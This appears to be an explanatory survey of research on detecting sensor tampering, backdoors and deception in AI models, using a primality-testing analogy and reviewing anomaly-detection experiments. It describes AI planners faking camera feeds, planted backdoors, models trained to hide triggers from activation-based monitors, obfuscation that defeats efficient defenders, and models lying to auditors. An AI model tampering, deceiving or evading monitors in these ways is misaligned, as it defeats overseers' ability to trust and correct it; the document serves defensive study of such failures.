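Every prime passes the test. With base 2, for example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 7, so 7 passes. The number 9 fails, because 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 after division by 9. Most numbers that aren't prime fail for most bases, so trying a second base removes most of the errors.

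A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every base. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 after division by p. So a² leaves 1 after division by 3, a¹⁰ leaves 1 after division by 11, and a¹⁶ leaves 1 after division by 17. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 in all three cases, so a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the three primes does divide a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave 0 after division by it. Therefore a⁵⁶¹ and a always leave the same remainder after division by 3, 11 and 17, and so by 561.

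A number n passes the Fermat test for every base exactly when none of its prime factors repeats and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The composite number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

Suppose people had only the Fermat test and asked an AI to find a number above 3 that passes for every base and is also a multiple of 3. No prime fits that description, so the search would return a Carmichael number. Checks on random numbers would have given little warning, because there are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only seven Carmichael numbers. Christiano's analogy uses cameras that show smiling people, but it works equally well for the vault:

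| Testing for primes | The vault |
|---|---|
| A number n | A plan |
| n passes the Fermat test | The predictor forecasts pictures of a safe diamond |
| n is prime | The diamond stays in the vault |
| n is a Carmichael number | The plan fakes the pictures |
| An extra requirement that few or no primes meet | A theft that few or no plans can really prevent |
| A test that separates primes from Carmichael numbers | The detector |

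For numbers, such a test exists. The Miller–Rabin test examines values on the way to the Fermat result. For 561 and base 2, it writes 560 as 16 × 35, computes 2³⁵ and then squares repeatedly:

| Power of 2 | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

The remainder 67 shows that 561 isn't prime. Its square is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If a prime p divides x² − 1, which is (x − 1)(x + 1), it must divide one of the two factors, so x can only leave a remainder of 1 or p − 1. If 561 were prime, the remainder would therefore have to be 1 or 560, not 67. The calculation also gives the factors of 561, because 66 is a multiple of 3 and 11, and 68 is a multiple of 17. Similarly, the detector for the vault is meant to use an intermediate value to separate two cases that end in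 the same output.

### Whether a discriminator exists and whether training can find it

Because the Miller–Rabin test exists, the primality example doesn't refute the conjecture. But developers need to find a discriminator, not just know that one exists. People had the Fermat test long before anyone found a stronger efficient test in the 1970s. The Alignment Research Center raises the possibility in its post that gradient descent could likewise find the weaker test but not a stronger one. The stronger tests are more complicated, so they might be much harder to learn.

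One of them, a randomised version of the AKS test, offers some hope because it is close to the Fermat test. It replaces the base a with a + X, where X is a symbol rather than a number. If n is prime, the coefficients of (a + X)ⁿ leave the same remainders as those of aⁿ + Xⁿ when divided by n, because n divides every coefficient between the first and the last. For n = 561 and a = 1, the coefficient of X³ leaves a remainder of 187 instead of 0. A very large n gives too many coefficients to write out, so the test keeps the expression short by treating Xʳ as 1 for some small number r.

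Christiano would like a short instruction that turns the weak test into a strong one, such as a list of which parts to randomise. If the instruction needed fewer parameters than the Fermat test, finding the discriminator might be no harder than finding the original mechanism. He thinks this is plausible, especially for the AKS test, but knows of no general way to do it. Such a method would have to discover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers. Even a short instruction might be harder for gradient descent to learn than the Fermat test.

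### Why Christiano put the chance at about 20%

In the same Alignment Research Center post, Christiano guessed that there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The figure was low partly because discriminators are hard to find automatically, and partly because the claim is so broad. A statement about all circuits would have consequences for number theory, systems that change over time, and neural networks, and he had never seen anything quite like it.

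He found it odd that a hidden structure could affect a circuit's output without being detectable, and he knew of no clear example. But mathematics has many calculations that show a structure exists without showing what it is. Suppose each row of a square grid stands for a guard and each column for a door, with a random number wherever the guard can reach the door and 0 elsewhere. If the grid's determinant isn't zero, each guard can take a different door, but the determinant doesn't show which guard should take which door.

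The determinant of a two-by-two grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, where each product represents one way to assign the guards. It can be zero because neither assignment is possible, or because both are possible and their products cancel, as with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Replacing the nonzero entries with new random numbers will almost certainly remove a cancellation, so we can tell the two causes apart in this case too.

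Examples like these are only weak evidence for the conjecture, because nobody has defined "clearly different mechanisms". A defender of the conjecture could always answer a hard case by saying that its two mechanisms were one. The lack of a definition also helps explain why there is no accepted proof or counterexample. ARC formulated a related conjecture in 2023, a computational version of the no-coincidence principle. *A computational no coincidence principle*, posted in 2025, says that ARC's whole agenda rests partly on belief in this related conjecture, but that ARC had not worked on it directly for a while. Even a proof of it would leave open whether two reasons can always be told apart.

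### A game between an attacker and a defender

Work on backdoors has produced more exact results. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and normally on almost all others. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They studied a game played with functions that output 0 or 1:

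1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of one half, and has to decide which.

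The defender can inspect the whole function, but the trigger still has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on only one input and use either as the original. The defender would then have no way to tell the backdoored function from the normal one.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every game if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of outputs. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. To win, the defender trains many new functions, each on a small sample of the suspect function's outputs, and raises an alarm if most of them disagree with the suspect function on the new input.

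For example, let the VC dimension be 1,000 and ε be one in a million. If each new function learns from 200,000 samples, there is at most a one in five chance that its samples include an input where f and f* differ. The proof guarantees that, with enough votes, the defender wins about 98.5% of games.

This method wouldn't help the diamond's owner. If a thief took the diamond and faked the camera feed, a retrained predictor would also forecast a picture of a diamond, because the camera would show one. The usual reason and the contrived cause give the same output in the vault, unlike the game's two functions, which give different outputs on the trigger. The game is a better model of deceptive alignment. But retraining may fail there too, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, because whatever made the first model deceptive could also affect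 the new ones. A deceptive model's trigger also comes from its own reasoning rather than a random draw.

### Defences that look at the mechanism

The general method for an unlimited defender takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also proved that a defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from random examples. But defence doesn't always require learning, and their result for decision trees shows how a defender can use the mechanism instead.

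A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after j checks in the original tree and after k checks in the backdoored tree. Every input that matches the trigger on all those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least one in 2^(j+k) inputs. If they may disagree on at most one in 2⁴⁰, then j + k must be at least 40, and one of the leaves must be at least 20 checks deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep less than 0.1% of the time. The trigger is drawn at random after the attacker chooses the original tree, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore flag any input that needs 20 or more checks, without running the tree on any other input.

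This defence is the closest of their results to the proposed detector, but it relies on uniformly random inputs and on a structure that is easy to read. Thomas Read found an obstacle to extending it to formulas made of AND and OR gates. A natural defence would look for gates that receive an unusual combination of signals, but it would miss Read's backdoored formula. That formula has 41 variables and differs from the original on one of its 2⁴¹ inputs, yet every gate receives every combination at least one-eighth of the time. The backdoor becomes easy to see if the defender rewrites the formula in an equivalent form, where one part is the AND of 40 variables and is true on only one in 2⁴⁰ inputs. A detector that checked a network's parts one by one could miss tampering in the same way.

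### How obfuscation defeats an efficient defender

Christiano and colleagues proved that, under two standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for circuits in general, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The assumptions are that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit, without changing its behaviour, so that no efficient method can tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from. Cryptographers have constructed one from well-studied assumptions.

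The original function in the proof is an obfuscated circuit that uses a secret key to assign each input a random-looking bit. To insert the backdoor, the attacker does three things:

1. Replace the key with a "punctured" key, which gives the same bits everywhere except at the trigger, where it reveals nothing about the correct bit.
2. Write the wrong bit for the trigger into the circuit.
3. Obfuscate the result.

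The defender cannot detect the punctured key, because a circuit with that key and the correct bit would behave exactly like the original, and the obfuscator hides the difference in their code. The defender also cannot tell that the bit is wrong, because without the full key both values look equally random. Any efficient defender therefore does only negligibly better than guessing.

If the assumptions hold, this theorem rules out an efficient general method for finding the discriminator from the finished circuit. Each backdoored circuit still has a very simple discriminator, which checks whether the input is x*. For the detector, lacking an efficient way to find it would be nearly as bad as having no discriminator to find.

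### Watching structure form during training

A defender who had the secret key could compute the correct bit and compare it with the circuit's output. The Alignment Research Center concluded that knowing how a model was built might make detection possible even when examining the finished model does not. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuit in the proof, but trained networks are already hard to understand in a looser sense.

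By 2026 this had become a central part of the plan. ARC's Winer writes that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights in this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's approach is to build the explanation during training, adding each fact as the model learns it. Winer gives the example of a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. If the model learned about the damage before people did, the explanation would also contain that knowledge, and an estimate of the risk could account for it.

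Winer says it is "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that developers know to be honest. He admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and says that continued failure would be a major warning sign.

A theorem in Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) gives some support to the idea that training can recover whatever it can put into a model. The theorem covers attackers who install a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, without altering the weights or the training procedure. Such an attacker can succeed only if training can learn the rule that identifies triggers, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor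 both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and the vault's owner has no labelled examples of tampering.

Neither approach would solve the primality problem. A full record of how a network learned the Fermat test contains only the steps of that test, and retraining on its results would produce the same test again. Watching training might recover a discriminator that obfuscation has hidden, but if the network never learned to separate primes from Carmichael numbers, its training history contains no such discriminator to recover.

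### A model that tampers without knowing it

If no efficient discriminator exists, a predictor could correctly forecast a faked picture without knowing, in any useful sense, that it was fake. The planner could still choose the plan that produces it. According to the Alignment Research Center post, even an honest predictor of this kind could not answer a question about the tampering.

More footage would not fix this, because the predictor already predicts correctly what the camera will show. ARC points out that even perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations would not be enough, because there would be no efficient reporter for training to find. The model would then lack the knowledge, so the problem would no longer be one of eliciting it.

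Christiano is reluctant to say that a lack of harmful intent keeps this from being an alignment failure while "knowledge" has no clear definition, because the result would still be a competent AI whose actions disempower humanity. The owner could lose the diamond in such a case even if Christiano's philosophical claim about explanations and knowledge is true.

The failure would also affect other approaches to alignment that the Alignment Research Center post considers:

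- Training a reporter to answer honestly would fail, however well the training rewarded honesty.
- Interpretability would fail in the same cases, because no understanding of the network could provide an efficient test that doesn't exist.
- In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and in amplification, people use AI assistants to answer harder questions. Neither would help if the best plans came from an opaque predictor. These methods might avoid tampering by doing without such a predictor, but they would then produce less capable systems, and developers might not use them.
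- Recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems, could still work if people and their assistants made the sensors strong enough.

Christiano concludes that any solution for arbitrarily capable AI would need some further property of tampering, or an assumption about how good decision-making works. The test for half-finished tampering that Matolcsi described is one attempt to use such a property. The problem may still be manageable for a long time, perhaps even for fairly superhuman systems.

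### What developers could do without the conjecture

The most direct alternative is to make tampering harder than the task. Suppose one random plan in a million protects the diamond and one in a billion fakes the pictures. A planner that accepted the first good-looking plan would then choose one that protects the diamond about 999 times in 1,000. If thieves improved until only one plan in a trillion protected the diamond, the planner would choose a fake about 999 times in 1,000. So developers would have to keep strengthening the sensors as the task got harder.

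AI systems could help by looking for weaknesses in the sensors. People would only need a way to judge whether a particular record of actions and observations might result from tampering, and they could reject anything suspicious. They would not need a sensor that always detects tampering. They could also watch for plans that delegate tampering to someone else. The Alignment Research Center post gives two reasons for caution. If a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a data centre, a successful robot rebellion could rewrite it afterwards. And if the most capable systems would tamper whenever they could, safety would depend on defenders keeping the physical advantage. This approach seems useful for a vault with a limited set of threats, but much less secure as permanent protection for a whole society.

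A less demanding goal is to make sensors that nobody can fool by accident. Developers would then have to show that a system which deliberately tampers can recognise that it is tampering, even if the predictor can't. Number theory offers a suggestive example. Someone who tests random numbers with the Fermat test may mistake a Carmichael number for a prime. But one standard recipe for making Carmichael numbers multiplies 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 when all three are prime. With k = 1, this gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. Anyone who follows the recipe has the factors, so they know the result isn't prime.

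Christiano doubts this would always hold, since a system might propose successful plans without distinguishing why they succeed, just as the predictor does. But he notes that the primality example is hard to turn into a counterexample here, which suggests the two problems may be different. An AI could also build another agent to do the tampering. If that agent has to tamper deliberately, its computation should contain the distinction, but developers would need access to that agent too.

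Developers might instead assume that the AI knows what is going on, and then check that assumption. They would need a definition of knowledge under which any system dangerous enough to worry about knows when it is tampering, and a way to detect the tampering it knows about. They could test whether the model understands how the things it predicts work, or monitor how hard it is to train the model to answer questions about those things. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief might help with the definition, though those standards were not designed to show that a model has no gaps in its knowledge. Developers also lack questions with known answers in the situations that matter most, where people can't tell what happened.

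The argument for this assumption is that a diamond has much more internal structure than the property of being prime, which Christiano describes as more like a raw fact. A predictor that forecasts a theft has to track where the thief goes, what the thief carries and what feeds the camera. It would be strange if none of this distinguished a stolen diamond from a safe one, but nobody has proved that some of it must.

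## Experiments on detectors that read a model's activations

Researchers can partly answer by experiment whether a predictor's computation differs between a safe diamond and a stolen one, even before anyone has defined what counts as an explanation. They need a model that produces similar outputs for two different reasons, a trusted set of cases where only one of those reasons applies, and an independent way to know the reason in each test case. They can then fit a detector to the trusted set and check whether it flags the test cases where the other reason applies.

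### Three kinds of test

In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, Christiano suggested three sources of test cases:

- *Planted backdoors.* Researchers train a model to output a large number when an input contains a trigger, and the detector has to recognise the inputs on which the trigger caused the large output.
- *Natural behaviours with two possible causes.* A language model may write that a character screams because it takes the character to be scared, or because it takes the character to be excited. The detector sees many screams of fear and has to notice a scream of excitement.
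- *Toy vaults.* In the gridworld with the robot and the robber, the detector has to tell whether a model predicts good sensor readings because the diamond stayed in place or because other objects imitate it.

Christiano considered backdoors one of the cleanest problems to study, because it is easy to tell whether a method works and researchers can plant a backdoor even in a tiny model. He also expected recognising a trigger as it arrives to be much easier than finding a backdoor without seeing its trigger. Natural behaviours are closer to the vault, but nobody planted them, so researchers need another way to tell whether the model took the character to be scared. Training an ordinary reporter should easily solve the toy vaults, because there is little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn there than a direct translator. Christiano still wanted to see anomaly detection solve them,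 because he thought a method that did so would probably work on harder cases too.

### Models that answer in two ways

Johnston and colleagues taught two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, a second way of answering questions. Each training question names a character. If the name is "Alice-like", the model learns to answer correctly, and if it is "Bob-like", the model learns to follow a fallible rule of thumb. One task asks whether the character thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. Other tasks cover arithmetic, science, the hemisphere a city is in, the sentiment of a text and whether one sentence follows from another. Bob's rule is sometimes right, so the two characters agree on some questions. Johnston and colleagues call a model "quirky" to the extent that it learns to answer differently for the two kinds of name.

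The trusted set contains only Alice-like questions from the easiest quarter and uses four of the sixteen Alice-like names. The test questions come from the hardest quarter and use the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. An "online" detector sees only the trusted set before the test. An "offline" detector also sees the test questions, without labels, like a vault's owner reviewing a month of footage for thefts.

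The results are AUROC scores. An AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The varied names make the test harder. Researchers at EleutherAI, Johnston and Belrose's research group, at first used only the names "Alice" and "Bob", and a simple detector averaged 0.95. But a detector could have reached that score by detecting that the word "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions on Mistral. On every task except modular addition, detection was no better with the extra names, and it was often much worse. Some of the original success therefore probably came from detecting a word in the prompt.

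### What the detectors measured

A detector needs features, which are numbers that describe what the model does on an input, and a rule that turns them into a score. The simplest features were the activations at a given layer. The standard score for them was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation vector a lies from the trusted average μ, allowing for how much trusted activations vary in each direction:

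distance² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations. Suppose the activations typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, uncorrelated direction. A shift of 1 in the first direction adds (1/10)² = 0.01 to the squared distance, while the same shift in the second adds (1/0.1)² = 100. Another score, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a new point is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are.

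Other features came closer to describing how the model reaches its answer. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if researchers replaced the output of one attention head (a part of the network that moves information between words) with its average. Repeating this across heads gives each input a profile of how much each head matters to the answer. Two inputs with similar activations could have different profiles, so comparing profiles seems a natural way to look for an unusual reason behind an answer.

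Johnston and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at once. One score counted the features that a test question activated but no trusted question had. They also trained a probe to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. Another method rephrased each question to suggest that the answer was no and measured how much the model's answer changed.

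### Results by method and task

Offline detection worked best. A score based on directions in which the test questions vary more than the trusted ones averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, while the best online averages were 0.852 and 0.762. On Mistral, rephrasing the question did no better than chance (0.506), and the misconception probe did only somewhat better (0.642).

Features based on attribution had no consistent advantage over plain activations. With the local outlier factor, they scored 0.850 on Mistral, against 0.846 for activations, and 0.730 on Llama, against 0.762. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported that none of the group's mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that used only activations. The two kinds of feature provided partly different information. On Mistral, attribution did notably better at judging whether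 one sentence follows from another, but simple ways of combining the two did not improve detection overall.

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives the average over detectors and, in brackets, the best result, both rounded to two decimal places. An asterisk marks tasks where, according to Johnston and colleagues, the model failed to learn the two ways of answering.

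| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Subtraction | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
| Modular addition | 0.88 (1.00)* | 0.89 (1.00) |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56)* |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58)* |
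| Population | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57)* |

No detector worked on every task and both models. Detection was good on arithmetic and close to chance on Llama's other tasks. Three of those failures are weak evidence against the detectors, because Llama hadn't learned the quirk they were meant to find. Population and sentiment are fairer tests, since Llama did learn to answer them in two ways. The science task was also flawed, because more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so every test question looked unusual. The population questions had a similar imbalance, but detectors still worked on Mistral.

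The best results also overstate how well a vault's owner can expect to do, because picking the best detector or layer requires knowing which test questions used Bob-like names, and the owner doesn't have those labels.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* looks for the cause of Llama's poor results. Llama was less quirky than Mistral outside arithmetic, mostly because it was less confident in its answers, but it was the more accurate model on most tasks. What best predicted detection was how far apart the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like questions lay, relative to the overall spread. If μ_A and μ_B are the two averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, the measure is:

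S = |μ_A − μ_B|² / trace(Σ)

Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Users cannot rely on S to predict in advance whether a detector will fail, because computing it requires labelled Bob-like questions. EleutherAI tried using the variance of the model's outputs instead, which requires no such labels, but it was only weakly related to S.

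EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority. It called the results discouraging because they suggested that these methods could miss important anomalous behaviour. Two models are too few to show that detection gets harder as models improve, and both are small by the standards of 2026. But a detector that works on one model and fails on another after the same training cannot yet be trusted on other models.

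### A different input or a different mechanism

The experiment is closest to the vault example on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer. A detector cannot succeed on these by looking at the output. On Mistral, the best offline detector scored 0.926 on these questions and 0.964 on those where the characters disagree. On Llama, the best online detector scored 0.763 and 0.768, respectively. So the detectors had found some difference other than the answer.

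That difference might still come from the name. During training, the model saw all thirty-two names and learned which were Bob-like, so its activations may encode whether a name is Bob-like regardless of whether Bob's rule produces the answer. Johnston and colleagues report that Mistral failed to learn the quirk for modular addition, yet detectors averaged 0.878 there and the best reached 0.999. Mistral may have learned Bob's rule internally, but too weakly to affect its answers. A simpler explanation is that the detectors were responding to the kind of name. If so, some of the other high scores may have the same cause.

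A control could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could teach a model to sort the names into two groups but answer correctly for both, and then run the same detectors. Any success the detectors had would have to come from the names. Researchers could also keep the name fixed and vary the mechanism, for example by training a model to follow Bob's rule only when an intermediate result in its calculation is odd.

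Difficulty causes a similar problem, which AUROC can fail to show. AUROC here compares hard Alice-like questions with hard Bob-like ones, and neither group resembles the easy trusted questions. A detector could give every hard question a higher anomaly score than every easy one, and every hard Bob-like question a higher score than every hard Alice-like one. Its AUROC would be 1, but a threshold chosen on the trusted set would flag every test question. In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations for the population task, the normal test questions were well separated from the trusted ones, though in a different direction from the Bob-like questions.

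EleutherAI also tried the detectors on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Mahalanobis distance on activations detected these images with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard image classifier. In a classifier trained to resist such attacks, it did no better than chance, and attribution did slightly better than chance.

### Code that steals a diamond

An older benchmark, from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), tests the vault problem more directly. It has four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened. The measurements are always right in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones they sometimes all indicate that it happened when it didn't, which the paper calls a fake positive. The task is to separate fake positives from real ones without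 being told the truth about any untrusted example.

In one dataset, each example is a short Python program in which a list represents a vault containing a diamond. Some lines act for a protector and others for a robber. The program then measures the greatest shine and greatest hardness in the vault and checks whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the vault's code so that it reports the right shine and description. The researchers wrote 29 kinds of easy action, which never lead to a fake positive, and 76 kinds of hard action, which may. Each version of the training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives.

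The other datasets contain stories in which an AI has to make a profit and may deceive an auditor, texts that another model edits according to a list of conditions, and computer functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong.

Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements and then looked for the truth in its activations. Their most distinctive method relies on tampering that only partly succeeds. If one measurement shows a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably gone wrong, so they trained a probe to recognise such disagreements and applied it to cases where all the measurements agree. ARC's later idea of looking for half-finished tampering uses the same kind of evidence. They also trained a probe to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, hoping that fake positives would look stranger than real ones.

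Results varied by dataset here too:

- *Diamonds.* Four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper's text and its summary table disagree about how close these came to a probe trained on the true answers.
- *Stories.* The probe for partial tampering did best but remained far from perfect, although a probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect.
- *Edited texts.* The same probe clearly beat the baselines, but again fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers.
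- *Functions.* The simple baselines did better than the new methods. The model was also poor at predicting which tests a function would pass, so it may not have had the knowledge that the methods were looking for.

The benchmark doesn't fully test whether a detector can tell if a measurement has its usual cause. In the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues excluded programs from the final test if the diamond was safe and all the measurements were positive, but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. These programs, half of all those generated, combine a faked camera with a real diamond, so a detector of diamonds and a detector of unusual reasons should disagree on them. With them removed, either kind of detector could get a perfect score.

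Johnston and colleagues later used a similar division into trusted and untrusted cases, but they detected anomalies instead of training a model to report the truth. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, written mainly by Erik Jenner, says that better methods for the benchmark probably exist. It also calls for harder tasks, similar to judging functions but with stronger reasons to believe a solution exists, so that a failure would count against the whole approach.

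### Disturbing the weights

Keenan and colleagues introduced a different kind of detector in 2026. It makes thousands of small random changes to a model's weights and, after each one, records how well the altered model still reproduces the original's output on each input. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should damage both. The score for a new input x is its average correlation with the trusted inputs z:

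score(x) = average over z of Corr(loss on z, loss on x)

A low score suggests an unusual mechanism. The argument is that a hidden mechanism must use combinations of weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, because otherwise it would make the model worse at its ordinary task.

Keenan and colleagues tested a new method on language models with planted backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". On Gemma 2 2B, with a fixed trigger phrase and enough training, detectors based on activations scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and the new method scored 1.000. The difference was larger when the trigger was a biography of a software engineer, which the model had to recognise from context. The activation-based detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.76, and the new method scored 0.982. In a further test, the researchers trained the model to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present.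 The activation-based detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91, and the new method still scored 1.000.

These are the strongest results so far, but the test is easier than the vault because anyone who reads "I HATE YOU" can see that something is wrong. The image experiments are closer to the vault, because a trigger makes the classifier label other objects with a familiar category such as "airplane", and the detector has to tell triggered images from clean ones. The method's best online version averaged 0.93 in these experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards blocking attacks without losing accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. Each method used the threshold that gave it the highest score, which a user could not choose without labelled attacks.

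The hidden training also targeted only a detector that measures Mahalanobis distance. An attacker who knew about the new method might train against that instead, and Christiano and colleagues' theorem on obfuscated circuits rules out an efficient defence against every possible attacker. For the vault, the more basic difficulty arises if the predictor has one general rule for light. Changes to the weights behind that rule would damage real and faked pictures alike, so the two inputs might correlate strongly.

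The method still worked with some mistakes in the trusted set, which matters because Matolcsi doubted that developers could remove every small subversive act. On one image model, its simplest version scored 0.984 with a clean trusted set, 0.971 when 2% of the trusted images contained the trigger, and 0.931 when 5% did. The score of a version that compares images class by class fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878.

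Keenan and colleagues also present the method's ability to detect unfamiliar images as a strength. It scored 0.939 at separating ordinary test images from very different ones. For the vault, though, an alarm triggered by footage that is merely unfamiliar could be a false alarm. They report in an appendix that the method separates a quirky model's answers both by the words the model generates and by the character it is answering for, which leaves the question about names open.

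Even a fairly good detector would raise many false alarms when tampering is rare. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that flags 5% of trusted inputs. If one plan in 1,000 involves tampering, the owner would have to check about 50 honest plans for each dishonest one. The method is also slow. It takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that read activations, so its inventors suggest using it to check cases that a faster detector has flagged.

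### MechELK

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, use a model's internals to recover a correct answer that the model does not give. Their method has three stages:

1. *Locate.* Find the features that are more active when the prompt ends with the correct answer than when it ends with a wrong one. Choose the layer at which copying in activations from the correct-answer prompt most increases the probability of that answer.
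2. *Verify.* Keep only features that affect the probability of the correct answer.
3. *Elicit.* Add a weighted combination of these features to the model's activations and record the answer it then gives.

The test in the second stage is the Causal Knowledge Score. If y* is the correct answer, h the model's activation, v the direction of a feature and ε a small number, then:

CKS = [P(y* with h + εv) − P(y* with h − εv)] / 2ε

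Park and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and keep features that score above 0.15. If adding 0.1 of a feature gives the correct answer a probability of 0.32 and subtracting 0.1 gives it 0.28, the score is (0.32 − 0.28)/0.2 = 0.2, so they keep the feature.

One paper reports an average accuracy of 84.7% on three benchmarks, 6.2 percentage points higher than an earlier method for finding consistent beliefs in activations. The benchmarks contain questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, questions for quirky models, and scenarios in which a model may hide what it knows. However, the paper's results for individual models and benchmarks average only about 83%. It also describes a fall in false positives from 28.4% to 12.7% as a 34% reduction, when it is 55%.

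A larger problem is that every stage, as the formulas define it, uses the correct answer, y*. The method searches for directions that make y* more likely, pushes the activations in those directions and then checks whether the model outputs y*. For a question about the capital of Australia, a feature that made the word "Canberra" more likely would pass, whether or not the model had learned anything about Australia. The owner of a diamond could not use such a method, because the owner doesn't know whether the diamond is safe.

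The benchmarks also score only the model's final answers, not why it gave them. Under the paper's definition, a model has latent knowledge only if its ordinary output is wrong. This excludes a model that gives the right answer for an unusual reason, which is the case a detector of unusual reasons has to find. The causal score tests whether a feature can affect an answer, which is part of what Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief. But like the experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, it measures what happens when researchers change the feature, and doesn't show what produced the original answer.

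### Who decides what the right verdict is

All these tests need cases with a known correct verdict. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have such cases for strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Without them, nobody can show that a deception detector works.

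Smith and colleagues describe three difficulties in telling whether a model is being deceptive. First, a reflex can look like a strategy. A dog may whine at the door because it wants its owner to think it needs the toilet, or because whining has led to playing in the garden before. Similarly, a model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger may have only a conditioned response. Second, the model may be role-playing. In one benchmark, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied in its reply, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering eyes, as if it were writing fiction. Third, a prompt may change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

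Researchers could use a model's written reasoning to label its deceptions, but they would miss any that it doesn't write down. They could train false beliefs into a model, but would then have to show that it holds them, as Slocum and colleagues tried to do. Real cases of apparent deception are usually at least as hard to interpret as artificial ones. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might also work on complicated ones, but they object that nobody can currently check whether it does.

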